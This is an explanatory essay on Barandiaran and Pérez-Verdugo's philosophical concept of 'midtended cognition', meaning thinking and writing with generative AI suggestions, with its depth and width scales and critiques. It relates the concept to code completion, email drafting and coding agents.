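# Midtended cognition: Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo on thinking and writing with generative AI

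## What problem did Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo see?

Midtended cognition is a concept in the philosophy of mind. Xabier Barandiaran and Marta Pérez-Verdugo, philosophers at the University of the Basque Country, use it for cases in which generative AI contributes to a text, drawing or piece of code while a person is making it, and the person still feels that the result is their own. The word sits between "intended" and "extended". Philosophers have traditionally held that an intended work starts within the person who makes it. Since the 1990s, some have also held that thinking can extend into tools such as notebooks. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo think writing with an AI fits neither description well.

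Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025) begin *Generative Midtended Cognition and Artificial Intelligence* with a conversation at a conference. Someone giving an opinion of the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze says "He is very inspiring, but his writing is too ..." and cannot find the word. A colleague offers "abstruse", and the speaker thanks them and finishes the sentence with it. On their reading, the speaker already thought Deleuze was abstruse and just could not finish the sentence, so accepting the word was enough to make it the speaker's own.

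That reading is plausible, though perhaps a little hasty. People searching for a word usually have a rough idea of what would fit, and several words might. When Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo gave the same unfinished sentence to ChatGPT, it continued with "dense and abstract for some readers". A speaker who accepted that ending would have come away with a milder opinion, limited to some readers, and might have been just as satisfied. So the source of the word can make some difference to what the speaker ends up meaning.

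Now suppose that an AI supplies the word. A colleague has views about Deleuze, and the speaker can ask her why she chose "abstruse" and argue with her about it. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo hold that an AI system has no aims or understanding of its own, so it is a poor substitute for her in that discussion. But it can offer a word in every sentence, and a company could tune it on the speaker's own emails, messages and papers until it suggested "abstruse" because the speaker tends to write that way. The suggestion would then come from outside the speaker and also, indirectly, from the speaker's own past. The problem is to explain what kind of thinking this is and how it differs from thinking with a tool or with another person.

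### Where the term came from

Barandiaran works on autonomy, agency and the philosophy of the cognitive sciences, according to the profile *Xabier E. Barandiaran* by Ikerbasque, the Basque science foundation. Pérez-Verdugo began a doctorate under his supervision on how digital technologies and their design shape people's autonomy, as she explains in her research profile, *Marta Pérez Verdugo*. The term "midtended" is slightly older than their joint paper. It comes from *Transforming Agency*, which Barandiaran and Lola Almendros of the University of Salamanca published on the research repository arXiv in July 2024.

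Barandiaran and Almendros asked whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are agents. They concluded that they are not, and then considered how these systems affect the agency of the people who use them. Some uses resemble having an assistant, such as asking for a summary in French that a five-year-old could follow. Writing with autocomplete seemed to them more intimate. They describe ordinary writing as two loops. In one, the writer and the growing text influence each other, often with little forethought. In the other, the writer stands back, reads, and decides whether a sentence is right or needs a rewrite. With pen and paper, or a keyboard and a screen, the person is at the centre of both loops. Language models disturb this because they are, in Barandiaran and Almendros's phrase, "constantly reading us and writing (for) us". Writers can feel that the text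 on the screen is their own even when they didn't type it.

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo extended this observation about text to drawing, music and anything else that a generative system can help to make. The journal *Synthese* received their manuscript on 30 July 2024, the same month that *Transforming Agency* appeared, so the two papers developed at more or less the same time. They posted a version to arXiv in November 2024 as *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024), with the noun spelled "midtention". *Synthese* accepted the paper in February 2025 and published it that year as article 137 of volume 205. The accepted manuscript spells the noun "midtension". On 14 April 2026, Barandiaran gave a research seminar at the University of Sussex titled *Transforming agency through generative midtended cognition*. Its abstract follows that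 of the *Synthese* paper almost word for word, which suggests that he had not revised the concept.

### Otto's notebook

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo wanted to go beyond the theory of extended cognition, which holds that things outside the brain and body can be part of a person's thinking. Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave the theory its classic statement in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They start with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape by 90 degrees in the imagination takes about a second. Turning it on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, and players often do this to find out whether the shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers saw no good reason to count only the first as thinking. They generalised this into what philosophers now call the parity principle, which says that if a part of the world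 does a job we would readily call cognitive if it were done in the head, then that part of the world is part of the cognitive process.

Their best-known example applies the principle to belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address, and goes there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry does for him what memory does for her. They add a twin of Otto whose body is identical to his but who once wrote down 51st Street by mistake. The twin walks to 51st Street, and the natural explanation is that he has a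 different belief, even though nothing in his head differs.

Otto's notebook qualifies because he consults it constantly, can easily get at the information, and automatically accepts what he reads there. Later writers call these conditions "trust and glue". Clark and Chalmers mention a fourth feature, that Otto consciously endorsed each entry in the past and that the entry is there because he did, but they doubt whether belief requires it. Whether it does hardly matters for a notebook, since its owner wrote the entries, but it matters a good deal for an AI's suggestion, because the speaker at the conference would be endorsing "abstruse" for the first time on hearing it.

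The conditions also have an all-or-nothing character that many philosophers came to dislike. Richard Heersmink (2014), in *Dimensions of integration in embedded and extended cognitive systems*, reviews the shift away from them. Otto's notebook is in fact not much like memory. Brains blend and rework what they store, whereas ink stays as it is, and people keep notebooks precisely because ink stays as it is. Following the philosopher John Sutton, Heersmink therefore looks at how tools complement the brain, and at how closely tool and user fit together. He measures the fit along eight dimensions:

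- information flow
- reliability
- durability
- trust
- procedural transparency, or how little attention it takes to use the tool
- informational transparency, or how easily the user can interpret what the tool presents
- individualization, or how far the tool suits one particular user
- transformation, the changes that come with using the tool

All of these are matters of degree, and none is meant as a strict requirement.

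The first dimension comes closest to the case of the missing word. Information flows one way from a clock to its reader, and two ways between a shopper and a shopping list. The exchange is denser when someone writes an academic paper, because a rough outline prompts details, the details prompt a change in the outline, and each step depends on the one before. Heersmink calls this flow reciprocal, but he still assumes that the writer supplies the content, which the page stores and makes easier to rework.

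Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo find this assumption throughout the literature. The early examples were mostly about memory, where a good external resource stays the same. Clark and Chalmers did describe the environment as "active", but they meant that it affects a person's thinking at the time. In one of their examples, a Scrabble player shuffles the letter tiles until a word comes to mind, somewhat like a person searching for "abstruse". The player does the shuffling, and the tiles affect the player's thinking without proposing a word.

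Once a tool proposes something, some measures of integration become hard to interpret, most clearly effortless use. If Otto consults his notebook without having to think about it, that is a sign that the notebook has become part of how he thinks, because only his purposes are involved. Pérez-Verdugo had earlier considered a smart racket that adjusts a player's movements to improve the stroke. The player may feel only an uninterrupted flow of play while the racket anticipates the stroke and alters it on a scale the player doesn't notice, so the feeling of ease doesn't show how much of the stroke is the player's. Clark seems less inclined to see a break with the past. In his article *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he describes it as "our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems" and treats AI as a further occasion for doing so.

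### The potter and the clay

A second theory, material engagement theory, gave Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo a better starting point because it deals with making things and does not treat materials as inert. Its author, the Oxford archaeologist Lambros Malafouris, argues in *Mind and material engagement* (2018) that much of thinking happens with and through things, as people handle them. He calls this "thinging", in contrast to the usual idea of thinking as something people do about things, often in their absence. For Malafouris, making a stone tool is a way of thinking, and the tool is more than a record of an earlier thought.

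His main example is the potter. The conventional account runs in one direction, from the potter's intention to make a certain vase, through the brain's commands to the muscles and the movement of the hands, to the finished vase. Malafouris, who studied potters at work in Greece, thinks this leaves out the clay. Wet clay gives way in some places and resists or sags in others, so the hands adjust, and the potter's idea of the vase changes along with the vase. Part of the skill is judging, at each stage, how far to shape the clay and how far to adapt to it. Malafouris also differs from Clark and Chalmers in where he starts. They begin with the mind as we know it from the inside and ask which outside things should also count as part of it. He begins with the handling of materials and thinks that our ability to think about absent things grew out of it.

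Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo adopt Malafouris's example of the potter and keep his view that the creative work happens where the hands meet the clay. They apparently do not accept everything that comes with it. Malafouris calls the potter's awareness of being an agent "largely an illusion" and holds that there is no agent apart from the action. But Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo's question about the borrowed word can arise only if the person is an agent whose sense of authorship matters. They also notice a limit to the example, because clay resists the hands but has no record of earlier pots and does not predict the hands' next movement.

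### Clay that shapes itself

Generative systems do produce such guesses. A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary (50,257 in GPT-3, the OpenAI model that Barandiaran and Almendros use as their example), and a selection step picks one of the likelier ones. The program adds this token to the end of the text, so that "Elephants don't play" becomes "Elephants don't play chess", and repeats the computation on the longer text. It continues until the model produces a token that means stop. Many image generators instead refine a noisy image over many passes, but they too build each step on the result of the last.

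As Barandiaran and Almendros describe GPT-3, it keeps no separate record of what it was doing and works only from the text so far. A person can therefore stop it after any token, delete a word, type half a sentence and let it continue, and its next prediction will take the change into account. With autocomplete, the person's words and the model's earlier words form a single string, which the model continues, so the two can produce a text together without either handing the other a finished piece.

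In training, a model predicts the next word of existing texts, and the training program adjusts the model to reduce the error. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo illustrate this with the opening sentence of *The Extended Mind*, which asks where the mind stops and the rest of the world begins. A model might first predict "Paris" as the last word, later "rest", and then "start", which is close to the "begin" that Clark and Chalmers wrote. A company can also make the predictions personal by continuing the training on one person's papers and correspondence, or by placing those documents in the input.

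Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo's central image for generative AI is clay that begins to shape itself by anticipating the potter's movements. The clay would draw on the whole history of pottery and every current catalogue, on the half-formed pot on the wheel, on what the potter has said about the job and the setting, and on the style of all the potter's earlier pots. The potter might feel the clay take hold of their hands and guide them, or might sit back and watch a pot appear. Either way, the pot's form now has two sources, whereas in Malafouris's potter's workshop it came from a single meeting of hand and material.

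This is why the paper is subtitled "Thinging with Thinging Things". The first "thinging" is Malafouris's word for thinking by working with materials, here digital ones such as text and images. The "thinging things" are programs, which make other things, including further programs. This second use stretches the word, because Malafouris describes thinging as "an act of consciousness" and Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo deny that these programs understand anything. When they apply the word to a program, it can only mean that the program keeps transforming digital material, each time starting from what it has just made.

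## What counts as midtended cognition?

Only some interactions with a generative system count as midtended cognition. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo define it in terms of an agent X (usually a person), a generative system Y, and a product Z, such as a text, a drawing or a piece of code. Midtension takes place when Y's contributions "become constitutive of the intentional generation of Z by X" and X keeps "some sense of agency or authorship" over Z.

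"Constitutive" is a demanding condition, because many things help a writer finish a paragraph without being part of the writing. Strong coffee, for example, may be a cause of the paragraph, but it supplies none of the words. A suggested word that stays in the sentence and affects how the next one begins is more plausibly part of the writing. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo offer no general test for distinguishing a part from a mere cause, and rely instead on an account of how the person's activity and the system's activity fit together.

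The making of Z must also be intentional. On the classical account, which Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo take from the philosopher Donald Davidson, an action is intentional when it is caused by a desire and a belief that the action will satisfy that desire. Because both must exist before the action, this account leaves little room for a suggestion that arrives mid-sentence, before the writer has settled how the sentence will end. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo prefer theories on which intentions take shape while people act, because then something outside the person can help form them. A follower of Davidson could reply that the writer forms a small new intention each time she accepts a word. That may be true, but the word would still have come from outside her, and they want to explain that outside contribution.

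The authorship condition is weaker. It requires only that X feel "some" sense of authorship, and this feeling may not match how far the work is X's own.

### Two loops

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo illustrate the idea with a professional designer. She thinks a client's request calls for a 1980s-style drawing that contrasts sharp and round shapes. She imagines figures on the blank page, then sketches them in pencil. Sometimes she follows her pencil lines, and sometimes she departs from them and imagines the whole picture rearranged. Later she inks and colours the drawing. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo then ask the reader to reimagine the process with a generative AI doing some of these steps. Having read the client's email and learned from her past designs, the AI might pencil in the lines that she then inks, and it would keep adapting as she drew. In 2024 they thought this "still relatively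 fictional", though partly real for programmers who used code completion heavily.

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo call the designer's activity the A loop. She looks, imagines, draws, and looks again at the drawing. The B loop runs in the machine, which adds something, takes the result as its new input, and adds something more. Both loops can run at once without midtension, as when an image generator produces versions of the same drawing for the same client in another window and the designer ignores them. For midtension to occur, the machine's contributions must enter the A loop, which means that she must "accept or adopt" them as part of what she is doing, and the A loop must remain intentional when she does.

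Writing has the same structure, but its A side contains two loops, drafting and editing, which Barandiaran and Almendros found in ordinary writing. A language model can enter either. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo see people adapting the motto "write drunk, edit sober", often credited to Ernest Hemingway. Some edit what the model writes, while others write freely and let the model edit.

These arrangements seem to me to differ more than the motto suggests.

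Writers who let a model edit their text give up much of the judgement they use to notice that a sentence isn't quite what they meant, whereas those who edit a model's draft still judge every sentence. Adoption depends on this judgement, so the definition of midtended cognition is harder to apply when a model edits than when it drafts. If the model does both, the writer may adopt the text only in the sense of leaving it unchanged.

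### Why people adopt suggestions

The simplest reason for a writer to adopt a suggestion is that it is the word she was about to use, or would have used with a clearer mind or more time, as with "abstruse". Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo add that she may also adopt a suggestion because it comes close to what she could have found by doing some research, or because it is what she would have written if she had read and understood another author. This last case, which they call "complicated ground", is hard to limit, because with enough hypothetical reading almost anyone would have written almost anything.

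They also list reasons that have less to do with prediction. A suggestion may feel close to the writer's own thinking, comfortably familiar, or like something she would say. She may also adopt it out of trust, laziness, or fear that her own standards are lower than the machine's.

Probably not all of these count as midtended cognition. Laziness alone does not seem to rule a case out, since people writing by hand also use stock phrases out of laziness and still intend to write them. Cases of fear are harder to include. If a student keeps a sentence because she thinks she could never write one as good, that same thought gives her a reason to feel that the sentence isn't hers. She uses it intentionally but may not meet the authorship condition.

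The content of a suggestion also matters more to some writers than to others. A writer who recognises the word she was looking for would have rejected a wrong one, whereas a lazy or frightened writer might have accepted any of a dozen. The definition sets no condition on why a writer accepts a suggestion, so both cases can count as midtension. That is defensible if the term only describes how a text came about, but then someone who knows that a text is midtended still knows little about how carefully its author chose the words.

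Acceptance rates don't settle the matter either. According to internal Google data reported by Fortune (2026), 70% of business customers' staff who used "Help Me Write", which drafts text in Gmail and Google Docs, accepted its suggestion. They may have done so because the tool predicted what they wanted to write, or because they didn't much mind how a work email was worded.

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo add in a footnote to these reasons that false statements, biases and reasoning errors were still holding back wider adoption. A writer who has to check every suggestion will be slow to treat it as her own.

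### Depth and width

Because adoption takes many forms, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo add two scales, depth and width, for describing particular cases. They base these on Heersmink's dimensions, adapted to cases where the content has two sources. Depth is how fine-grained the exchange is, and width is how much context the system draws on, which they illustrate with academic writing.

| Level | Depth: the scale of the exchange | Width: the context the system draws on |
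|---|---|---|
| 0 | A finished work, such as a text, song or picture | The last word typed |
| 1 | A creative unit, such as a sentence, a paragraph or a musical phrase | The whole previous sentence |
| 2 | A word or a note | The whole text in progress, with its notes and early drafts |
| 3 | Details of perception and movement that people rarely notice, such as single letters | Material beyond the text, such as papers to cite, the journal's guidelines and teaching notes |
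| 4 | The body's sense of its own position and movement, as with a prosthesis | Everything the person has ever written and read, and perhaps heard and seen |
| 5 | Neural activity, through a brain-computer interface | (no such level) |

The two columns are independent, so a system can be at level 0 on one scale and level 4 on the other. Width measures what a system draws on beyond its general training, since Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo assume that every system has already learned from an enormous body of human work. They concede that the scale is an idealisation, because it assumes that a system uses its context accurately. For example, a program with access to all of a writer's emails can still pick the wrong one.

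Width combines the situation in which someone is writing with that person's own history, though the two can vary independently. In another footnote, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo suggest keeping "width" for the situation and adding a third dimension, "length", for the history. Product designers already treat the two separately. Google's *Improvements To Help Me Write in Gmail* (2026) announced one feature that adds width in this narrower sense, by pulling relevant facts from a user's files and emails, and another that adds length, by imitating the tone and style of the user's earlier emails. A newcomer with a full project folder but no old emails would get plenty of width and almost no length.

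Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo place midtension on a scale of depth. The shallow end is what they call conversation, the exchange of finished works or whole creative units, as when someone asks an image generator for a picture or co-authors each write a section and then revise the others'. Conversation can be narrow or wide. A landlord who chooses new wall paint for a tenant and a mother who gives her child a requested decoration for a new home both provide something finished, but the mother knows much more about the person who will live with it. The deep end is introtension, in which a system would act at the level of the nervous system. They consider this "luckily" still out of reach for the public. Midtension lies between the two, deeper than the exchange of complete creative units and reaching as far as the sensorimotor level.

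The boundary between midtended cognition and conversation is blurred. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo give a sentence as one example of a creative unit, which would make an exchange of sentences a conversation. But when they say that midtension is deeper than complete creative units, their examples are an email, an image and a song. A whole suggested sentence could therefore count as either. It probably helps to ask what the person is making, since one sentence is a small part of an article but may be an entire text message.

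The other boundary raises a problem for the definition. People rarely notice what happens at level 3, and it is unclear how they can adopt a contribution they don't notice. For example, Pérez-Verdugo's smart racket alters a stroke while the player is making it. The player could be said to adopt the change by playing on, but that is a much weaker kind of adoption than choosing a word. Bodily prostheses, at level 4, have no clear place because they lie beyond the sensorimotor level but do not act on the brain.

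The definition and the scale can also conflict. Someone might ask a chatbot for a complete wedding speech, change nothing, and feel that the speech is her own. She has the sense of authorship, but the exchange is at depth 0, which makes it conversation. The two are probably best reconciled by treating depth as evidence of whether the word "constitutive" applies. A person who exchanges single words with a system has hundreds of chances to accept its contributions, reject them or change direction because of them, while the woman with the wedding speech had only one.

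Midtended cognition does not require a machine, since the definition covers generative systems "artificial or otherwise". Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo say that many human intentions are in a sense socially midtended. Their main example is jazz improvisation, in which band members respond to one another at a finer scale than complete pieces or solos. Width matters here too, since musicians who have played together for years have more shared context to draw on than musicians who met that evening.

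### One paragraph written three ways

Suppose a historian is writing an article about a canal and needs a paragraph explaining why the company building it never finished.

She could ask a chatbot, in a single prompt, for a paragraph explaining that the company ran out of money, and paste in the hundred words it returns. The exchange is at depth 1, or depth 0 if the paragraph is all she is making. The width is about 1 because the chatbot has only her one-sentence request to work from. She had decided on the explanation before the chatbot produced anything.

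With inline suggestions, she types "The company abandoned the canal because" and her word processor suggests "it could not compete with the railway". She had meant to write about money. She accepts "it could not", types "pay its labourers" herself, and then accepts another suggestion, "once investors had turned to the railway". She hadn't thought of that, but it fits the company's accounts as she remembers them. The depth is 2, because she is working with words and short phrases, and the width is 2, because the program draws on the article so far. One of the two parts of her explanation began as a suggestion, and it would be hard to say exactly when she came to intend it.

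Now suppose the program also has her archive of articles, notes and letters. After "because", it offers "its shareholders stopped answering calls for money", a phrase from her doctoral thesis. She accepts it at once because it sounds like her, but the thesis was about a different canal, and the familiar wording has no bearing on whether the claim is true of this one. The depth is still 2, but the width is at least 3 and would be 4 if the archive also held everything she had read.

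| Method | Depth | Width | Kind of exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 1 (or 0) | 1 | Conversation |
| Inline suggestions, accepted and changed | 2 | 2 | Midtension |
| Inline suggestions tuned to her archive | 2 | 3 to 4 | Midtension |

A reader could not work out these scores from the finished article, because they describe how she wrote the paragraph, and any of the methods could have produced the same words. She might also use all of these methods in one afternoon. The scales therefore apply to stretches of work, and a tool has a score only for a particular way of using it.

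### Tools in 2026

Inline completion of code fits midtension best. According to the documentation for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, the assistant GitHub Copilot shows dimmed text at the cursor while a programmer types. The programmer can accept all of it, just the next line or just the next word, or dismiss it and keep typing. Accepting word by word puts the exchange at depth 2, and accepting a whole block puts it at depth 1. Copilot uses the current file and other open files, so its width is 2 or 3.

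Copilot also enters the editing loop. *Building Long-Distance Next Edit Suggestions* (Duvvur, Mittal and Simmonds, 2026) describes how its predictions of a programmer's next change expanded from the code near the cursor to the whole file. In an example listed under "Changing intent" in the VS Code documentation, a programmer renames a class from "Point" to "Point3D". Copilot proposes adding a third coordinate and, once the programmer accepts, including it in the distance formula. Each accepted edit leads to the next suggestion, so the two loops are nested about as closely as the definition could require.

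Help Me Write, by contrast, takes a short prompt and returns a whole email in the user's own style, with details from the user's files. The exchange has a depth of 0 and a width of 3 or more. The email may well feel like the user's own work, but that feeling would come from the width, and the exchange is still a conversation.

Coding agents, which carry out a task over many steps and return the result, are also closer to conversation. In Cursor, an AI coding tool, programmers can run several agents at once, and these can keep working while the programmer is offline. The B loop then runs many times without involving the A loop. InfoQ's *Cursor 3 Introduces Agent-First Interface, Moving beyond the IDE Model* (2026) quotes a user who complained that the new interface "makes you lose any connection to your code". One complaint is weak evidence, but it is what one would expect from the depth scale.

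Programmers have nevertheless moved towards agents. InfoQ reported that Cursor had 2.5 times as many inline completion users as agent users in March 2025, but twice as many agent users as inline completion users by the spring of 2026. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) reports a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers. On average, they said that agents had fully written about 47% of their code in the previous month, and that they had written about 38% themselves with some AI assistance and about 27% without any. (The figures add up to more than 100% because respondents chose from ranges.) Midtended code would fall mostly within the 38%, along with code that developers wrote after asking a chatbot for advice.

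### The plateau that Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo expected

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo expected midtension to spread quickly if AI kept progressing, along with uses of AI closer to social interaction. But they were unsure that AI would progress much further. They wrote that the technology "might be showing signs of fatigue and plateauing", in which case midtension might not expand very far. Such doubts were common at the time. Reuters' *OpenAI, others seek new path to smarter AI* (2024) described unexpected delays in building ever-larger language models, and efforts to overcome them with new training techniques.

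AI progress sped up instead of reaching a plateau. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index of capability, found that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, a few months before *Synthese* received the manuscript. The group also found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared. Scores for models without such reasoning have risen by 6 points a year.

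Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo thought the technology could develop along both of their scales, width and depth. Width has clearly grown, as the changes to Gmail show. Depth has grown in some ways, since inline suggestions now reach further into a programmer's editing, but programmers also give much of their work to agents that return it finished. A likely reason is that word-by-word help is most useful when a system can suggest the next line but can't yet do the whole job. Better models can therefore reduce midtension as well as spread it, at least where people mainly want the result. Poets and philosophers, who often find out what to say by choosing the words, have less to gain from handing over the whole job.

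## Is it really different from using a tool or working with a person?

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo place midtended cognition between using a tool and working with a person, both of which philosophers already know how to describe. They therefore need one argument that a generative system is more than a tool and another that it is less than a colleague. The arguments rest on different theories of mind, so a reader can accept one and reject the other.

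### More than a tool

Part of the case for distinguishing generative AI from a tool comes from Pérez-Verdugo's 2022 article on transparency, or effortless use. Philosophers had often taken transparency as a sign that a tool is part of its user's thinking, but her example of a smart racket can feel transparent while it alters the player's stroke. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo attribute this to depth, meaning that the racket makes its corrections at too fine a grain for the player to notice. Something similar could happen to a writer whose sentences flow because her word processor keeps finishing them.

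How much this proves depends on how important transparency is to extended cognition. Smart, Andrada and Clowes argue that it is "neither necessary nor sufficient for cognitive extension". If they are right, the racket example removes one sign of extended cognition but does little damage to the theory. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo also do not discuss the objection that older devices already work this way. For decades, anti-lock brakes have altered what drivers do with the pedal, faster than any driver could, and they don't seem to call for a new kind of cognition. The racket is similar because it improves a stroke that the player has already chosen, whereas a language model can supply part of what the writer ends up saying.

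A version of the argument based on predictive processing comes closer to this. In this theory, the brain constantly predicts sensory input and corrects itself when it is wrong. It can also reduce the error through action. The brain predicts the sight and feel of a moved hand, and the hand moves to make the prediction come true. Similarly, a typist anticipates a word on the screen and then types it. With autocomplete, the word is already there. Barandiaran and Almendros suggest that the environment may then be delivering, for the first time, "the very predictions that the brain-body is about to make" about the effects of its own activity. They are tempted to call this a short-circuiting of agency.

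Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo offer the idea only to readers who take predictive processing at face value. Even on that view, their comparison of autocomplete to injecting signals into the body's movements seems to go too far. A suggested word reaches the writer through her eyes, like any other word, and she can be surprised by it, dislike it and type something else, whereas a signal sent to her muscles would already have moved her. Their point about timing is more convincing. A suggestion that appears before she has settled on a word can become the word she expects. It is then hard to say that she preferred it to the alternatives, because she never thought of any.

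Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo also compare their view with that of Peter-Paul Verbeek, a Dutch philosopher of technology. In 2008 Verbeek argued that technologies can be directed at the world in their own way, and that this directedness can combine with a person's into a "composite intentionality". For instance, a thermal camera detects heat, and its user sees the world as the camera detects it. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo object that Verbeek's technologies are directed only at the world, while a generative system is also directed at the person using it.

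That describes autocomplete well, but it also describes some devices that don't help anyone write. In *Before You Think*, Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026) discuss watches that monitor the body and may alert their wearers that they are stressed or ought to rest. Such a watch is directed at the person, but midtension also requires a system to add something to what the person is making. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo think earlier theories left this out, including their own 2023 account of technology, in which they assumed that only the person could contribute in this way.

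### Less than a colleague

A system that adds content and adapts to the person begins to look like a partner. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo concede that the case of the missing word may have more in common with social cognition than with extended cognition. Enactivists hold that minds arise from a living agent's activity and its interaction with its surroundings. Their concept of "participatory sense-making", in which people work out meanings together through the interaction itself, would suit such a partnership. Barandiaran and Almendros compare social understanding to dancing with another person rather than playing chess by mail. But participatory sense-making requires at least two agents, and they deny that a language model is one.

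Their standard comes from a 2009 paper that Barandiaran wrote with Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde. It sets three conditions for agency, and a bacterium swimming towards sugar meets them all.

| Condition | What it requires | The bacterium | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuality | The system produces or sustains itself, and so sets itself apart from its surroundings | Its metabolism makes its own parts and the membrane around them | Not met: people build and maintain the model, and its own activity doesn't affect it directly |
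| Normativity | Keeping itself going makes some things good or bad for it | Sugar feeds it and poisons break it down | Not met: developers set its goals from outside, and it has nothing to lose |
| Interactional asymmetry | The system is the source of its dealings with its surroundings, and regulates them by its own norms | It swims up the sugar gradient | Partly met: it reacts to prompts, but by working from its own output it can partly steer itself |

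Some of the evidence for these verdicts is out of date. Barandiaran and Almendros write that models never "realize" a mistake unless someone prompts them, but reasoning models now often catch and correct their own errors mid-answer. Coding agents that work for hours on one short request also arguably come closer to interactional asymmetry than the chatbots of 2024 did. Neither change would alter the overall verdict, because a model that corrects itself still gets its standard of correctness from training. The verdict therefore rests on individuality and normativity, which come close to requiring that an agent be alive. Barandiaran and Almendros allow that a network of habits can sustain itself somewhat as a metabolism does, but they don't think language models have such a network.

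The third condition also raises a problem for midtension itself that neither paper discusses. Barandiaran and Almendros explain the condition with the example of a hospital patient in a nurse's care. The nurse may do exactly what is good for the patient, but the action isn't the patient's, because the patient isn't its source. By the same reasoning, a writer who accepts a generated phrase is the source of the acceptance but perhaps not of the phrase. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo could answer that she keeps regulating the process by rejecting other phrases and deciding where the sentence goes. That seems right if she is attentive, but if she isn't, their own theory of agency suggests that midtension is partly a loss of agency.

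Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo use the model's training to explain why text from a system without purposes reads as if someone had a purpose in writing it. People wrote the training texts to persuade, explain or give directions, and a model that learns to continue such texts takes on their structure. They call the resulting behaviour purpose-structured. Further training, often on people's ratings of the model's answers, keeps its behaviour within what people expect and want, which makes it purpose-bounded. Human action, by contrast, is purposeful because the person cares whether it succeeds.

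Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo restate this using the philosopher John Searle's distinction between intrinsic and derived intentionality. A person's thoughts have intrinsic intentionality because they are about things in their own right. A stop sign has only derived intentionality because it means "stop" only by virtue of people having made it and put it there for that purpose. A city's road signs can work together to slow traffic near schools and send it down the wider avenues, though no sign understands anything. Suppose an AI designs a similar arrangement of signs from some initial rules and a vast record of the city's traffic. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo say the AI has second-order derived intentionality and its signs have third-order derived intentionality. Barandiaran and Almendros count a little differently, saying that a model reaches the third order when its own products shape its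 later output, as in step-by-step reasoning.

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo think the novelty is that something with derived intentionality can generate more of it. Compilers are an awkward case for this claim, because since the 1950s they have turned programmers' code into machine instructions that also serve the programmers' purposes. But a compiler carries out the purpose of one program, whereas a language model draws on the purposes of countless writers, none of whom had the sentence it produces in mind. That difference probably matters more than the number of orders of derived intentionality.

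### The novelist and the ghostwriter

Few papers discuss midtended cognition by name. *Disembodied creativity in generative AI* (2025), by the Barcelona scholars David Casacuberta, a philosopher, and Ariel Guersenzvaig, who works at a school of design, discusses it critically. They agree with Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo that language models are not agents and that creating with them is a new kind of process, but they doubt that it is a good substitute for the older kind.

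Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo distinguish being inspired by a system from creating with it. Someone might ask a model for an idea, get the suggestion of a city skyline at sunset in geometric shapes, and draw it herself. They regard this as using an instrument, which needs no new term. She might instead have the system make the picture and keep it with few changes. Their example from writing is a novelist who describes the events of the next chapter in a prompt and gets back the whole chapter. They call this a midtended process, and say it is more like a busy politician hiring a ghostwriter than like writing a novel.

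The comparison with a ghostwriter is fair, but Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo would not call the novelist's chapter midtended, because a chapter returned for a single prompt counts as conversation on their depth scale. Casacuberta and Guersenzvaig's misreading is understandable. They draw largely on Barandiaran and Almendros, who had no depth scale, and the definition alone would include the chapter if the novelist felt that it was hers. Their distinction between inspiration and a finished work also leaves out the central case, in which a suggested phrase stays in the sentence. Such a phrase is more than inspiration but much less than a finished work.

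Casacuberta and Guersenzvaig's more general argument about the hand is that skilled makers know more than they can put into words, while a prompt can contain only words. They illustrate this with a documentary about the architect Frank Gehry, who looks at a model of one of his buildings, dislikes it and cannot yet explain why. In another scene he is stuck again until he sees that the cardboard should be corrugated. He says so, and his model maker does it. This is an odd example for their purpose, because Gehry doesn't use his own hands. He gives a short spoken instruction, rather like a prompt, and judges the result. A writer can judge a suggested phrase in the same way.

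The remaining part of the objection is about how people acquire that judgement. Gehry had been making and looking at models for decades. Casacuberta and Guersenzvaig draw on Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus's account of how novices become experts. They argue that people who create only by prompting stay near the novice stage because they always work through explicit instructions. Inline suggestions need no instructions, so this argument doesn't apply to them directly. But a learner who accepts suggested phrases before she has struggled to find her own may never learn to recognise and refuse bad ones.

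Casacuberta and Guersenzvaig would like interfaces to involve the hand again, for example through tools for editing a generated image with the mouse. Their remedy for prompting looks a good deal like midtended cognition, because such tools would move the exchange away from conversation and towards midtension on the depth scale.

### Can the extended mind absorb it?

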